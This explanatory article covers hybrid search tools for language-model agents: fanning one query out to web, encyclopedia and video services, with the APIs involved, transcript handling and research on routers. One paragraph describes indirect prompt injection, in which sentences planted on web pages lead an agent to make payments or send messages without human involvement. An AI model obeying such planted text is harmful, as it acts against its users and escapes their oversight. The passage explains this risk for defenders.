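# Hybrid search for language-model agents: one query to the web, an encyclopedia and a video index

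## What is a hybrid search tool, and how does an agent use it?

A hybrid search tool sends one query to several search services, in this case a web search engine, an encyclopedia and a video index, and returns their results together. The tool is used by a language model, the kind of text-generating program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model learns from a fixed body of text, so it needs to look things up when a question depends on recent events or on details it never stored reliably. Researchers have published little on this exact combination of services, so most of the evidence comes from search engines that blend several kinds of results for people and from agents that search only the web.

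### Agents, tools and context

Anthropic defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. The loop separates an agent from a plain chatbot, which gets a question and writes an answer. An agent writes a step, gets a result back, and uses that result to write the next step, until the task is finished.

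A model can only write text, so it cannot run a search by itself. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, divides the exchange into five steps. An application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. The application runs the code, sends the output back, and the model then writes either an answer or another call. Each tool on the list comes with a name, a description and a specification of its inputs, and the model has little other information about it. OpenAI suggests that people who write these descriptions check whether an intern could use the function correctly given only what the model gets.

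The model's context is everything it can read at a given step, including its instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the output of earlier tool calls. Models process text in tokens, which are pieces roughly the size of a short word, and a context can hold only a limited number of them.

The scaffold (some engineers say harness) is the program around the model that assembles the context and carries out the calls. Its instructions affect how often a model searches, but in one comparison of two OpenAI models, most of the difference came from the models themselves. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 user prompts to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and the older o4-mini for 634. When the researchers gave o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its count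 fell to 478. The opposite swap raised GPT-5.3-chat's count only to 169.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers with retrieved documents in its context. In the simplest version, software retrieves documents once, before the model starts to write. An agent retrieves them while it works, as often as it needs to. This is slower, as Anthropic concedes, but later searches can build on earlier ones.

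Search does not always improve the answer. Amani and colleagues took the prompts for which each model had chosen to search and reran them without search. With search, GPT-5.3-chat's factuality score rose from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had searched for 825 of the 1,000 prompts, fell from 3.41 to 3.29. A language model scored the answers, and its scores were within one point of human scores only 67 to 77% of the time, so the Claude result is better read as a lack of improvement than as evidence that search made the answers worse.

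### One question through the tool

Suppose a person asks an agent, "How do I tie a bowline, where does the knot come from, and is it safe for climbing?" The bowline makes a fixed loop at the end of a rope. The hand movements are easiest to follow on video, and the history is the kind of thing an encyclopedia covers. The safety question needs a page written by people who know about climbing accidents, and the web has such pages. The call below is made up, but the web pages in it are real.

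The scaffold puts the question into the model's context along with a description of the search tool. This description can be very simple. In *WebSwarm* (2026), a system of cooperating search agents, the search tool takes a single query and an optional time range, from the past hour to the past year. A hybrid tool could take the same inputs, and the model would not have to name a service. It might write "bowline knot how to tie origin climbing safety". Agents normally shorten questions in this way. Amani and colleagues found that nearly 80% of user prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all of the queries that agents wrote had fewer than 10 to 15. People typing into a search box typically use two to four terms.

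The tool now sends those eight words to all three services at the same time, which is called fan-out. (Amani and colleagues also use this word for an agent that issues several different queries at once.) The query is a compromise, since "bowline" alone would work better in an encyclopedia and "origin" is of little use in a video search. The agent could write a separate query for each service instead, but that would take three calls.

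Each service answers separately. The video index returns a tutorial. The encyclopedia returns an article on the knot, whose name seems to appear first in John Smith's *A Sea Grammar* (1627). In 1954, excavators found a very similar knot on the rigging of an Egyptian pharaoh's ship. The web engine returns a statement by the British Mountaineering Council. The tool merges the three lists, for instance by each result's rank, and returns them as text, which the scaffold adds to the context. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) trains search agents with a prompt in which the documents appear between tags that label them as information, and the model must write down the key points after each search before continuing.

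The model can then open a page, search again or answer. Opening a page often requires a second tool. In *WebSwarm*, this tool takes a web address and a goal, and another agent extracts the content relevant to that goal, so the model that called the tool may never see the full page.

To answer this question, an agent needs to read beyond the snippets. Reference works generally call the bowline reliable, then add that it can work loose without a load and slip when pulled sideways, so a snippet that ends too early includes only the praise. The British Mountaineering Council (BMC) has a page, last edited in 2012, about a coroner's case in which a climber's knot had apparently failed. The BMC accepts a correctly tied bowline for tying into a harness, but calls a stopper knot (a second, backup knot) imperative in case the bowline loosens or the climber has tied it wrongly. It also contradicts a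 climbing instructor whose statement the court heard, and who had apparently said that a bowline will ordinarily come undone without a stopper knot.

The word "stopper" is now in the context, so the model might search for "bowline stopper knot climbing harness". Amani and colleagues saw this pattern in real conversations, where later queries borrowed more from earlier results and became more specific about dates, places and names. The new search might turn up an article in the magazine Climbing, which rates the figure eight as much less likely to come undone. The same article suggests a double bowline with a backup for people who take big falls, because a figure eight can tighten until nobody can untie it, as happened to one climber who had to cut the rope.

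The number of rounds depends on the question. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison takes ten or more. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, the median number of queries per prompt ranged from two on Claude to four on Grok, xAI's chatbot.

The model then answers, ideally with a link to the video, a cautious sentence or two of history and a clear warning about the backup knot. Some of the answer may still come from the model's memory. Amani and colleagues could not trace 15 to 20% of claims, or more, to any page the search had returned. Those claims scored worst for factuality, with 2.84 on ChatGPT against 3.47 for claims directly followed by a supporting citation.

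### Two meanings of "hybrid search"

Search engineers usually mean something narrower by "hybrid search". Microsoft's *Hybrid search using vectors and full text in Azure AI Search* describes it as a single request that runs a keyword search and a vector search in parallel over one index and merges the two lists of results. Keyword search scores a document by how often the query's words occur in it, with extra weight for rare words. For vector search, a neural network first turns every text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The engine then looks for the lists closest to the query's.

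Keyword search and vector search have different weaknesses. *Balancing the Blend* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the query "red sports shoes". Keyword search finds the exact phrase but misses "sneakers", while vector search finds "running shoes" but is less dependable when the exact word matters. Someone who has forgotten the name of the bowline and types "loop that won't slip" needs vector search, but someone who types the knot's catalogue number needs keyword search.

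This kind of hybrid search is now common. *PILLAR* (2026) lists Elasticsearch, OpenSearch, Weaviate and Azure among the products that have it built in, and cites a test in which Anthropic cut the rate of failed retrievals from 3.7% to 2.9% by adding keyword matching to a vector system. Many simple RAG systems still use only vectors.

A tool that queries the web, an encyclopedia and a video index combines services, each with its own collection, owner and ranking rule. Any of these services may run keyword and vector matching internally. Within one index, both methods rank the same documents, so a document can get credit for ranking high on both lists. A video or an encyclopedia article seldom gets credit from a second list, because it usually sits in only one of the collections. Wang and colleagues found, in tests on 11 datasets, that one weak retrieval method can make the combined result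 substantially worse. A weak service might well do the same to a three-service tool, but this is a guess, since their experiments combined methods over shared collections.

### From federated search to aggregated search

Searching several collections at once is older than language models. *Federated Search* (Shokouhi and Si, 2011) surveys the research. A central program, the broker, receives a query, forwards it to the collections most likely to hold an answer, and combines the results. The original motive was to reach material that ordinary web engines could not copy into their indexes. PubMed held more than 20 million biomedical records, and the legal service Westlaw offered federated search over more than 30,000 databases. FedStats, a portal for American government statistics, turned to federated search because it could update its central index only every three months.

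Metasearch engines such as MetaCrawler applied the idea to the web. They usually kept no index of their own and sent each query to several engines in parallel. One estimate that Shokouhi and Si cite put the overlap between the indexes of Google and Yahoo below 45%, so it was worth querying both. The engines behind today's chatbots also differ sharply. Amani and colleagues found that youtube.com was among the dominant sites in the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but was absent from Claude's. A separate video index would therefore add more to some agents than to others.

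Shokouhi and Si divide the broker's work into three problems. First, the broker needs a description of what each collection holds. Some collections supply statistics about their vocabulary; for the rest, the broker has to send trial queries and analyze the documents that come back. Second, it must select collections for each query, because searching all of them takes too much time and bandwidth. Third, it must merge the results, which is difficult because scores from different collections are not comparable.

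Web search companies faced a fourth problem, how to present the results, when they began to mix media. The Korean engine Naver blended multimedia answers into its default results in 2000, and Google followed in May 2007 with "universal search". Arguello's *Aggregated Search* (2017) surveys the research on such systems, whose specialised services are called verticals. An aggregated search system has to select verticals and also decide where on the page to put the images or the news, and in what form. Arguello describes several differences from federated search. One company normally runs all the verticals, so it can learn from its own records of users' clicks. The items are of different kinds and do not fit into one common index. The system may also select no vertical if none suits the query, and it usually keeps each vertical's results together in a block.

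A hybrid search tool for agents falls between aggregated and federated search. It mixes types of content, as aggregated search does. But as in federated search, a developer who connects three outside services often knows only what their search interfaces return. Describing three services and selecting among them is a small job compared with Westlaw's, but merging their results is no easier. Presentation needs rethinking because earlier designers laid out pages for human readers.

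### When the reader is a model

An agent's operator pays for useless search results that a person could skip for free. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches, however many results each one returns, and also bills the results as input tokens, both during the search and in later turns of the conversation. In a sample exchange from Anthropic's documentation, answering a question about the mathematician Claude Shannon's birth date takes one search and 6,039 input tokens. Agents leave much of what they retrieve uncited. Amani and colleagues counted an average of 43 web addresses per prompt on ChatGPT, which cited about 13% of them. Some of the uncited pages still supported claims in the answers.

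Models also get worse at recalling what is in their context as it grows. Anthropic reports this for all models, though some decline more gently. This happens partly because the architecture relates every token to every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs, and ten times the text makes a hundred times the pairs. Results from a second or third service lengthen the context even when they aren't useful. Newer versions of Anthropic's search tool let the model write code that filters the results before they enter its context.

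On a results page for people, according to Arguello, position signals relevance, a still frame and a running time mark a video, and a news item shows its publisher and date. A model usually gets fields of text instead, so most of this layout is lost. Anthropic's tool, for example, supplies the address, title, content and date of the site's last update. Returning only text is a convention, since OpenAI also allows tools to return images. But when the results are text, the tool has to identify a video in words. Microsoft is previewing a separate retrieval path for agents, with a response format designed for them.

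The last difference is that an agent can act on what it reads. Example tools in OpenAI's guide include one that issues refunds and one that sends email. If an agent with tools like these also reads the open web, a sentence on a stranger's page can cause it to make a payment or send a message without any person being involved. Attackers plant sentences for this purpose, a technique known as indirect prompt injection.

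## What do web, encyclopedia and video searches each return?

The three services behind a hybrid search tool differ greatly in how much of each source they return. A web search can return thousands of words of page text. Wikipedia's search interface returns titles with a fragment of each article, and YouTube's returns titles and descriptions but none of the videos' content. An agent may be able to answer directly from web results, but after finding a promising video, it still has to get the video's content.

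### Web search: links or page text

A web search engine builds its index with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. Brave sells two ways to search its index of billions of pages.

The older one suits a results page that people will read. According to *Service APIs*, Brave's guide for programmers, each result has a title, an address and a short description, plus up to five more excerpts if the developer asks for them. One request returns at most 20 results, and a developer can page through ten such sets, for a maximum of 200 results per query. Quotation marks require an exact phrase, a minus sign excludes a word, and "site:" limits the search to one website. Other settings restrict results by date, country or language.

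The newer interface, LLM Context, which Brave launched in February 2026 for language models, returns text from the pages themselves. It runs one web search and selects the passages most relevant to the query, which can include tables, code, forum posts and YouTube captions. By default it returns up to about 8,192 tokens from at most 20 pages. A full response drawn from 20 pages averages about 410 tokens, or 300 words, per page, but a single page can supply up to 4,096 tokens. Brave suggests 2,048 tokens for a simple fact and 16,384 for complex research.

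Extracted text saves the agent a step, but it contains only selected parts of the page. A longer passage is less likely than a snippet to omit the warning about the bowline, but the ranking may still leave out the chunk that contains it. The agent can't use LLM Context to read the rest of the page, since the interface accepts queries, not URLs.

To get a page's text, an agent needs a page reader. KodeAgent, a toolkit for building agents, includes a simple one whose code is public. It downloads the page's HTML and deletes elements that seldom hold the main text, such as menus, footers, sidebars, forms and embedded frames. It then looks for an element that the site has labelled as the main content and extracts the text. It cuts the text off after 20,000 characters, roughly 5,000 tokens, and adds a note saying so. An agent can raise the limit to 50,000 characters.

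Each of these steps can lose something useful. KodeAgent deletes every header element, and on many news sites an article's header holds the author's name and the date. Charts drawn as vector graphics disappear. Links lose their addresses, and a table becomes a single column of words and numbers that doesn't show which row a number came from. The reader does not run JavaScript, so it misses text that a page loads that way. Advertisements in ordinary boxes also stay in the text. The deletion list contains labels such as ".ad" and ".sidebar", but the code compares them with the names of HTML elements, and no element has those names.

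Many pages never reach the agent because they require a login or block automated visitors. If a page blocks it, KodeAgent returns an error and suggests trying a different source. Crawlers face similar obstacles, and they cannot index pages they have not discovered.

The date on a search result is an imperfect guide to how fresh the page is. Brave uses whichever date reported by the page seems most relevant, such as publication or last modification, and leaves the field empty if it knows of none. An old article with a trivial correction can therefore look new. Developers have to turn on a separate field to see when Brave last fetched the page. According to Brave's *AI Search*, the technical reference for LLM Context, the service returns cached content by default and fulfils requests for uncached content only as far as it can.

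### Wikipedia: a search engine built for names

Wikipedia's search engine, CirrusSearch, indexes nearly the full text of every article, including text from shared templates. According to *Help:CirrusSearch*, a user manual for MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, the engine ignores capitalization and question marks. It also reduces words to their stems, so a search for "swim" also finds "swimming" but may miss "swam". It lists the matching articles or shows a message that no page has all the words. Someone who types an article's exact title into the search box goes directly to the article instead of the list.

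An encyclopedia search returns a list of articles. By default, MediaWiki includes each article's size, word count, time of last edit and a snippet. The snippets are short and can end mid-sentence. In the sample result for Jupiter in MediaWiki's *API:REST API/Reference*, the excerpt describes a gas giant with a thousandth of the Sun's mass "but two-and-a-half" and ends before the comparison with the other planets.

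So the agent, or the tool on its behalf, has to fetch the article separately. KodeAgent's Wikipedia tool fetches only the summaries of the top three articles, so reading further into an article takes another request. The tool skips pages that list the meanings of an ambiguous name, and returns those meanings only if it finds nothing else. An agent that searches for "Mercury" may therefore read about the planet and the metal without learning that the name has other meanings.

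Short queries suit this engine because an article has to contain every word in the query. *Add snackbar when lexical search yields no results*, a task on Phabricator, the public task tracker of the non-profit behind Wikipedia, the Wikimedia Foundation, gives an example from February 2026. In Wikipedia's Android app, the Greek for "When did Pluto stop being a planet" returned no results. Searching for "Pluto" alone would lead to the article where a reader would expect the answer.

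In early 2026 Wikimedia's researchers compared the existing keyword search with a prototype vector search, which they call semantic search. They ran 600 queries through both and scored the top ten results against relevance labels (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Run evaluation of 2 or more search models using benchmark dataset*). Keyword search was better at finding the right article for short and medium-length queries, which make up about 80% of what people type. Vector search was substantially better only for questions and for queries of eight words or more, about 5% of the total. At finding the right paragraph, the two were about equal on short queries, and vector search was slightly better on medium ones.

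These results come from one small vector model, and the team planned to try others. The test also compared engines rather than different wordings of the same question, so it doesn't measure how much an agent gains by shortening its query. Still, the made-up query in the bowline example, "bowline knot how to tie origin climbing safety", has eight words, which puts it in the group where keyword search fell behind. A thorough article on the knot could drop out of the results because it never uses the word "origin".

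Most people already search Wikipedia by name. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *how many search queries are using natural language vs keywords*, Wikimedia staff examined nearly eight million queries from one week of September 2025 and graded a sample by hand. They estimated that 3.9% were clearly in natural language (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 5.5%), or 7% under a looser definition. Keyword queries typically had one to five words, and natural-language queries had three to ten.

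Wikimedia has been testing a search that handles questions better. Wikimedia Foundation's *Readers/Information Retrieval/Phase 1* describes a pilot that adds vector results to the keyword results in the Android app, starting with Greek in late February 2026. The new results are sections or paragraphs rather than whole articles. Text such as "It lost this status in 2006" can be hard to interpret outside its article. Engineers who built an earlier index of paragraphs therefore prefixed each passage with its page title and section name before computing its vector, and reported on Wikimedia Phabricator that this made a difference. At Wikimania 2026, the Wikipedia community's annual conference, Wikimedia's *Can cats see in the dark?* still presented the new search as a demonstration and an early experiment, so it is safer for an agent to assume that its queries go to the keyword engine.

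Edits to Wikipedia usually appear in its full-text search within minutes, and a delay of half an hour is normal, according to MediaWiki. The separate index behind title suggestions updates once a day, so a new article can take two days to show up there. The edit time in a search result applies to the whole article, so a recent time may reflect only a minor change to an article whose main claim is ten years old. Programs can read every article's revision history, so an agent can check when a sentence first appeared and cite the exact version it read.

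Encyclopedia search misses subjects that have no article and names that editors have not anticipated. One editor told Wikimedia that typing "NZ" instead of "New Zealand" often works, but fails a reasonable portion of the time. The search is also weak on practical instructions, because an encyclopedia is more likely to describe a knot than to explain how to tie it.

### Video: finding it is not the same as watching it

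A video index can match a query against the title and description, the speech, or the pictures. Titles and descriptions take little computation to search, but the uploader writes them and may leave out most of what the video covers. Captions or automatic speech recognition make the spoken words searchable.

To search a video's images, software takes still frames, for instance one per second, and applies vector search to them. A neural network trained on images paired with text gives similar lists of numbers to a picture of a knotted rope and the words "knotted rope". At one frame per second, an hour of video produces 3,600 images to process and store. A single frame can show a finished bowline, but not the order of the moves that made it.

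YouTube estimates relevance from how well a video's title, tags, description and content match the query. It does not explain how it analyses the content, so outsiders cannot tell how much speech or pictures affect the ranking. It also uses how long other people watched the video after the same query, and whether the channel seems to have expertise in the subject. A signed-in person's search and watch history can also change the results.

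Google's *Search* describes the interface that programs use to search YouTube. A search returns five results by default and 50 at most. The results can include channels and playlists unless the developer asks only for videos. Developers can filter videos by publication date, length and whether they have captions. Google warns that new videos may be slow to enter the index, and that a list sorted by date may be incomplete.

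The interface also allows only 100 searches a day. Amani and colleagues measured a median of two to four queries per prompt, so a hybrid tool that forwarded every query to YouTube would use up its allowance after roughly 25 to 50 prompts.

Google specifies that each video result contains the video's title, description, channel, publication date and thumbnail images. It does not include the running time or any of the transcript. From this result alone, an agent can't determine whether a video called "How to tie a bowline" shows the knot being tied correctly. If the agent then describes the steps, they come from the model's memory or another source, and a link to the video beside them misleads the reader about where they came from.

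### Getting a transcript and cutting it up

Google's *Captions*, the official way to download captions, requires permission to edit the video, which an agent doesn't have for strangers' uploads. KodeAgent instead fetches transcripts with an unofficial library, which fails if the uploader has disabled subtitles or no transcript exists. Brave's LLM Context can also return captions among its extracted text. A developer who has the audio file can run speech recognition on it, which KodeAgent also supports, though names and technical terms may be transcribed incorrectly.

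The transcript of an hour of speech at 150 words a minute is 9,000 words long, or roughly 12,000 tokens at three words for every four tokens. That is about twice what Anthropic's sample search used, and more than Brave's default limit for an entire search. Only about 20 minutes of the transcript would fit within Brave's default limit of 4,096 tokens for a single page.

The usual remedy is to split the transcript into passages and retrieve only the relevant ones. Common caption formats such as SubRip and WebVTT store a start and end time with each line, which usually lasts a few seconds. A program can join consecutive lines into passages of about a minute and save each with its start time. An hour of speech becomes about 60 passages of about 200 tokens each, so the five best matches take up about 1,000 tokens. Letting neighbouring passages overlap by a line or two helps when an explanation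 runs across a boundary. Adding the video's title to each passage helps for the same reason as adding the article's title to a Wikipedia paragraph.

The start times in a video's transcript let the agent link to the right moment, so a person can check a claim without watching the whole video. KodeAgent's transcript tool discards the start times when it joins the lines into one block of text, so anyone checking the agent's answer has to search the video by hand.

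Even a perfect transcript leaves out whatever the video shows without words. Someone teaching how to tie a bowline might say "bring this end up through here, round the back, and down again", which is nearly useless without seeing their hands. Many tutorials have no speech at all, only music and on-screen text. Captions often fail to show who is speaking, which matters in an interview or a debate. For a lecture, though, the transcript may hold nearly everything an agent needs.

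Frames can fill some of these gaps if the agent's model accepts images and the tool can access the video file. The only images YouTube's search interface provides are thumbnails, which uploaders often choose to attract viewers. For the knot, several frames in order, each next to the words spoken at that moment, would be much more useful than the frames or the words alone.

### One question, three queries

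For the bowline question, the web query can be specific, the encyclopedia query needs little more than a name, and the video query should resemble a title an uploader would write.

| Service | Query | Settings | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | bowline climbing harness safety | Extracted text; no date limit, since old safety advice may still apply | Open the best page and look for warnings outside the extract |
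| Encyclopedia | bowline | Articles only | Fetch the article and find the part about the knot's history |
| Video | how to tie a bowline knot | Videos only, under four minutes | Get a timed transcript or frames before describing any steps |

KodeAgent's instructions for its web search also recommend short queries of two to five words. For the video search, it is better not to require captions if the agent only needs to pass on a link. Captions give the agent something to read, but requiring them could exclude the most helpful video, such as a silent close-up of hands tying a knot.

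The tool could accept a different query for each service in a single call, and send the same query to all three only when the model fills in one field.

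## Should every query go to every service?

A tool that accepts a different query for each service still needs a rule for deciding which services to call. The simplest rule is to call all of them every time. A developer can also build in a router, a small program or model that reads the query and picks services before any search runs. Or the agent can choose, either by filling in a field such as "services: encyclopedia, video" or by calling one of three separate tools.

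Fan-out works best when the query reveals little about what the user wants and the services are few, fast and cheap. Someone who types only "bowline" may want the knot's history, a demonstration or an accident report, and fanning out covers all three. A router makes more sense with dozens of sources, or when some of them are slow, expensive or mostly irrelevant and past queries show which ones were useful. The agent has an advantage over a router that receives only the query, because it has the whole conversation in its context. If it already has the history of the bowline and now needs a demonstration, it can call the video index alone.

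*Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chakraborty, Dahal and Gupta, 2025) surveys RAG systems that draw on separately held collections. It describes querying every collection as suitable for small setups with trusted participants, and cautions that routing adds complexity and can reduce accuracy. Three services make a small setup, so a router is worthwhile only if its benefits outweigh those drawbacks, although the open web is not a trusted participant.

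### Waiting for the slowest service

When searches run in parallel, the wait is as long as the slowest search, so leaving out a service saves time only if that service is the slowest. *HierSearch* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that search both a local collection and the web, and estimates 0.044 seconds for a local search and 2.30 seconds for a web search. If both ran at once, skipping the local search would save no time, while skipping the web search would cut the wait from 2.30 seconds to 0.044.

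Delays also become more common as services are added. If each of three services independently takes more than three seconds on 5% of calls, at least one will be late on 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of queries sent to all three. With a three-second timeout, the tool stops waiting and returns whatever has arrived. It then needs to report that a service timed out, or the agent may treat missing video results as evidence that no video on the subject exists.

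Choosing which services to query also takes time. Tan and colleagues estimate that each token of reasoning takes 12.57 milliseconds, so about 183 tokens, a longish paragraph, take as long as a web search. An agent that reasons for that long about whether to skip the web saves no time. On a set of multi-step questions, Tan and colleagues' own system, which selects its sources, took an estimated 14.79 seconds per question. R1-Searcher, which sent each query to every source in parallel, took 8.84 seconds despite making twice as many web searches. The slower system got 53% of answers exactly right, compared with 46.5% for R1-Searcher.

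Fan-out also costs money and uses up quotas. YouTube's limit of 100 searches a day is the tightest among these services, and videos are of no use for many questions.

### UniversalRAG: choosing among text, tables, images and video

*UniversalRAG* (Yeo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a tool that searches the web, an encyclopedia and a video index. Its system has six kinds of collection: Wikipedia paragraphs of at most 100 words, longer Wikipedia documents, tables, images, full videos, and clips cut from those videos. A router picks one or more of them, or none if the question needs no search. The paragraphs suit simple facts and the longer documents questions that combine facts from several articles. The researchers hold every collection themselves, and the system does not search the live web.

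They tried two kinds of router, trained and prompted. The trained routers are small models, the best with 2 billion parameters, that give each collection a probability and select those above 0.8. The prompted routers are general models, such as GPT-5, that use written instructions and a few examples to name the collections to search.

Yeo and colleagues tested the system on ten benchmarks, ranging from exam questions that need no search to questions about YouTube videos more than an hour long. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, generated all the answers in the main comparison. The average scores below mix accuracy with measures of word overlap and similarity, so they are not percentages of correct answers. The right-hand column comes from a second test, on six benchmarks not used to train the routers.

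| What the system searched | Ten familiar benchmarks | Six unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.59 | 38.75 |
| All collections | 34.07 | 39.15 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs only (the best single collection) | 37.26 | 42.62 |
| GPT-5's choice | 39.26 | 44.39 |
| The best trained router's choice | 42.40 | 44.07 |
| The ideal choice | 42.45 | 46.24 |

On the familiar benchmarks, searching everything did worse than searching nothing. The same happened with the two other answering models tested. On Natural Questions, a set of real queries typed into Google, adding the other collections cancelled nearly all the benefit of searching the encyclopedia. The F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 28.98 without any search, 51.32 with encyclopedia paragraphs alone and 30.02 with all collections.

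The harm would probably be smaller with a hybrid search tool. Yeo and colleagues gave fairly small models results from every collection at once, including video frames. An encyclopedia or video search typically adds only a short list of titles and fragments, and a current frontier model is probably better at ignoring what it doesn't need. The result is more of a concern for developers who plan to fetch the full content from every service before the agent asks for it.

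Some questions need more than one collection. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how many statues of people stand on the Michigan Soldiers and Sailors Monument. The model answers eight from the text alone and six from an image alone, but correctly answers nine when given both. Letting the best trained router pick several collections also raised the word-overlap score on WebQA, a benchmark of questions about text and images, from 67.93 to 70.22.

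### The modality gap

A developer could avoid routing by putting articles, images and videos into one index for vector search. But embeddings, the lists of numbers that such a search compares, tend to cluster by type of content, which researchers call the modality gap. A written query therefore lies closer to written items than to videos, even if a video holds the answer.

In Yeo and colleagues' tests, one shared index returned only text for a sample of 200 questions from each benchmark. The shared indexes found the right type of content 25 to 36% of the time, compared with 95.28% for the best trained router and 68.22% for GPT-5.

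The paper's Proposition 2.1 describes the gap mathematically. It writes the similarity between a query *q* and an item *c* as

s(q, c) = α · **1**{m(q) = m(c)} + β · r(q, c) + ε

Here *m* is the type of content, and the bold term is 1 if the query and the item have the same type and 0 otherwise, so α is a bonus for matching the query's type. The function *r* measures relevance, β is its weight, and ε is random noise. According to the proposition, if α is large enough compared with the variation in relevance, a shared index is less likely to return the required type of item than a router followed by a search within the chosen collection.

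The proof considers the top result. Say the query is text and the answer is in a video. A video can come first only if its score beats that of the best text item, bonus included. With |R| videos, |S| text items and a spread of σ in the rest of the score, the probability of this is at most

|R| · |S| · exp(−α² / 4σ²)

This limit falls towards zero as α grows relative to σ. The router's chance of choosing video stays at its accuracy, *p*, so the router does better once α is large enough. With a trillion items of each type, σ = 0.01 and a router that is right 80% of the time, a bonus of about 0.17 is enough.

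The proof assumes that relevance varies randomly around the same average for every item. In a real index, one video may match the query far better than anything else, and its score could overcome the bonus. The proposition also concerns only the type of item, and finding any video is easier than finding the right one. When only the top result was counted, the system with the best trained router retrieved 21.38% of the relevant items, compared with 13.84% for the best shared index.

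None of this is a reason to avoid fan-out to separate services, because each service ranks its own items and a video is never ranked against an article during the search. But the gap can return if the tool then merges the lists by scoring every item with one multimodal model.

### Routers on unfamiliar questions

The trained router's 95% score depends on how Yeo and colleagues decided which choice was right. Existing datasets do not record the best collection for each question, so the researchers mostly labeled questions by the benchmark they came from. For example, they assigned every question in Natural Questions to paragraphs and every question in HotpotQA to longer documents. They trained the router on 30% of each benchmark and tested it on the rest.

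Questions from one benchmark tend to be alike, so a router can do well by recognising the benchmark without learning much about what a question needs. Questions from LVBench, a video benchmark, may be especially easy to spot because GPT-4o had reworded them all to make sense without the video. Questions from a hybrid tool's users won't contain such clues. The labels can also be unfair to GPT-5. In one case, it chose no search for a question that the answering model could handle from memory, but this counted as an error because the question was labelled as needing a search.

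The six unfamiliar benchmarks are a better guide. On a slightly different measure of accuracy, the best trained router fell from 95.81% to 71.29%, while GPT-5 rose from 72.33% to 77.38%. The trained router's lead over searching only paragraphs shrank from 5.14 points to 1.45, while GPT-5's lead fell only from 2.00 to 1.77. Using the trained router when it was confident and GPT-5 otherwise gave 80.71% accuracy and the highest score of any real router, 44.71.

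Half of the unfamiliar benchmarks use written text, which helps the system that searches only paragraphs, and their labels again came largely from the benchmark. Even so, a developer without a record of past queries would do better to start with a prompted model than to train a router on public benchmarks.

### RAGRoute: a router that takes less than a millisecond

Using GPT-5 to choose between three services is expensive. *Efficient Federated Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Lightweight Routing* (Dhasade, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGRoute, a small neural network with three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units. For each source, it takes the query's embedding, the average embedding of the source's documents, and a code identifying the source, and estimates the probability that the source is relevant. In batches of 32, this takes 0.4 milliseconds on a GPU and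 0.8 milliseconds on a CPU.

Its training labels are closer to real use than UniversalRAG's. On two of three benchmarks, the researchers retrieved 50 documents from every source and had a second model, a reranker, score them against the question. A source counted as relevant if at least one of its documents ranked in the top 15. The label depends on what the search returned, so two questions from the same benchmark can have different labels.

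RAGRoute cut communication by up to 80.65% and total time by up to 52.50%, both in a test that divided Wikipedia into ten clusters of similar articles. The router contacted 1.93 clusters per question on average. Few developers have sources that divide so neatly by subject. In a test on medical questions with four real collections (PubMed, Wikipedia, a set of textbooks and the clinical reference StatPearls), the router contacted 2.98 of the four and saved 19.94% of communication. That is probably closer to what a three-service tool would save.

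The accuracy results also favour fan-out slightly:

| Sources searched | Ten Wikipedia clusters | Four medical collections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.35% | 60.58% |
| Random choice, same number as RAGRoute | 71.74% | 64.98% |
| RAGRoute's choice | 76.09% | 65.64% |
| All | 77.10% | 66.96% |

On the medical questions, RAGRoute beat a random choice of sources by only 0.66 points. With three of the four sources searched on average, even a random choice seldom misses much relevant material.

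Searching everything was the most accurate option here, but it hurt results in UniversalRAG. The most likely reason is that Dhasade and colleagues always passed the best 15 documents to the answering model, however many sources had supplied them, so extra sources gave the reranker more to choose from without lengthening the context. If this is right, developers should worry more about how much of the output reaches the model than about how many services the tool calls.

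The time savings also come from the reranker. On the Wikipedia clusters, reranking took 6.27 of about 10 seconds when the system searched every cluster, and 1.21 seconds with RAGRoute. The system spent little time waiting for the sources. A tool that merges lists by rank alone has no reranking step to shorten, so a router would save it much less time.

RAGRoute assumes that the developer can average the embeddings of all documents in a source, which is impossible for the open web or YouTube. Removing this average from the router's inputs made little difference on the medical questions, where the share of relevant sources that the router found fell from 83.35% to 82.33%. The developer would still have to collect queries and run them through every service to get the labels.

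A router can also learn from the quality of the results a service returns. Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers*, first taught a small language model to match queries to specialised search agents by topic. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, basing part of the reward on how relevant and trustworthy the retrieved results were. Such a router can learn that the web gives better results for "how to untie a jammed bowline", even though the query seems to call for a video.

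They measured performance with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results appear near the top of the first ten. Their router scored 0.771, while two prompted models, Amazon Nova Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.594 and 0.552. The gap was widest on queries where the obvious specialist was a poor fit. On those, the router scored 0.918 and the two models scored 0.539 and 0.490. Each decision took about 120 milliseconds. However, language models supplied the relevance scores used in training, and most of the authors work for Valyu AI, which has an interest in the result.

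### When the agent chooses

*Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes Tencent's Yuanbao search agent, which has separate tools for web, image and video search. All three use the same input and output formats. The model can make several calls in one step, so it can choose to search several services at once, with a query written for each. A single tool with a "services" field allows much of the same flexibility and can also merge the results before the model reads them.

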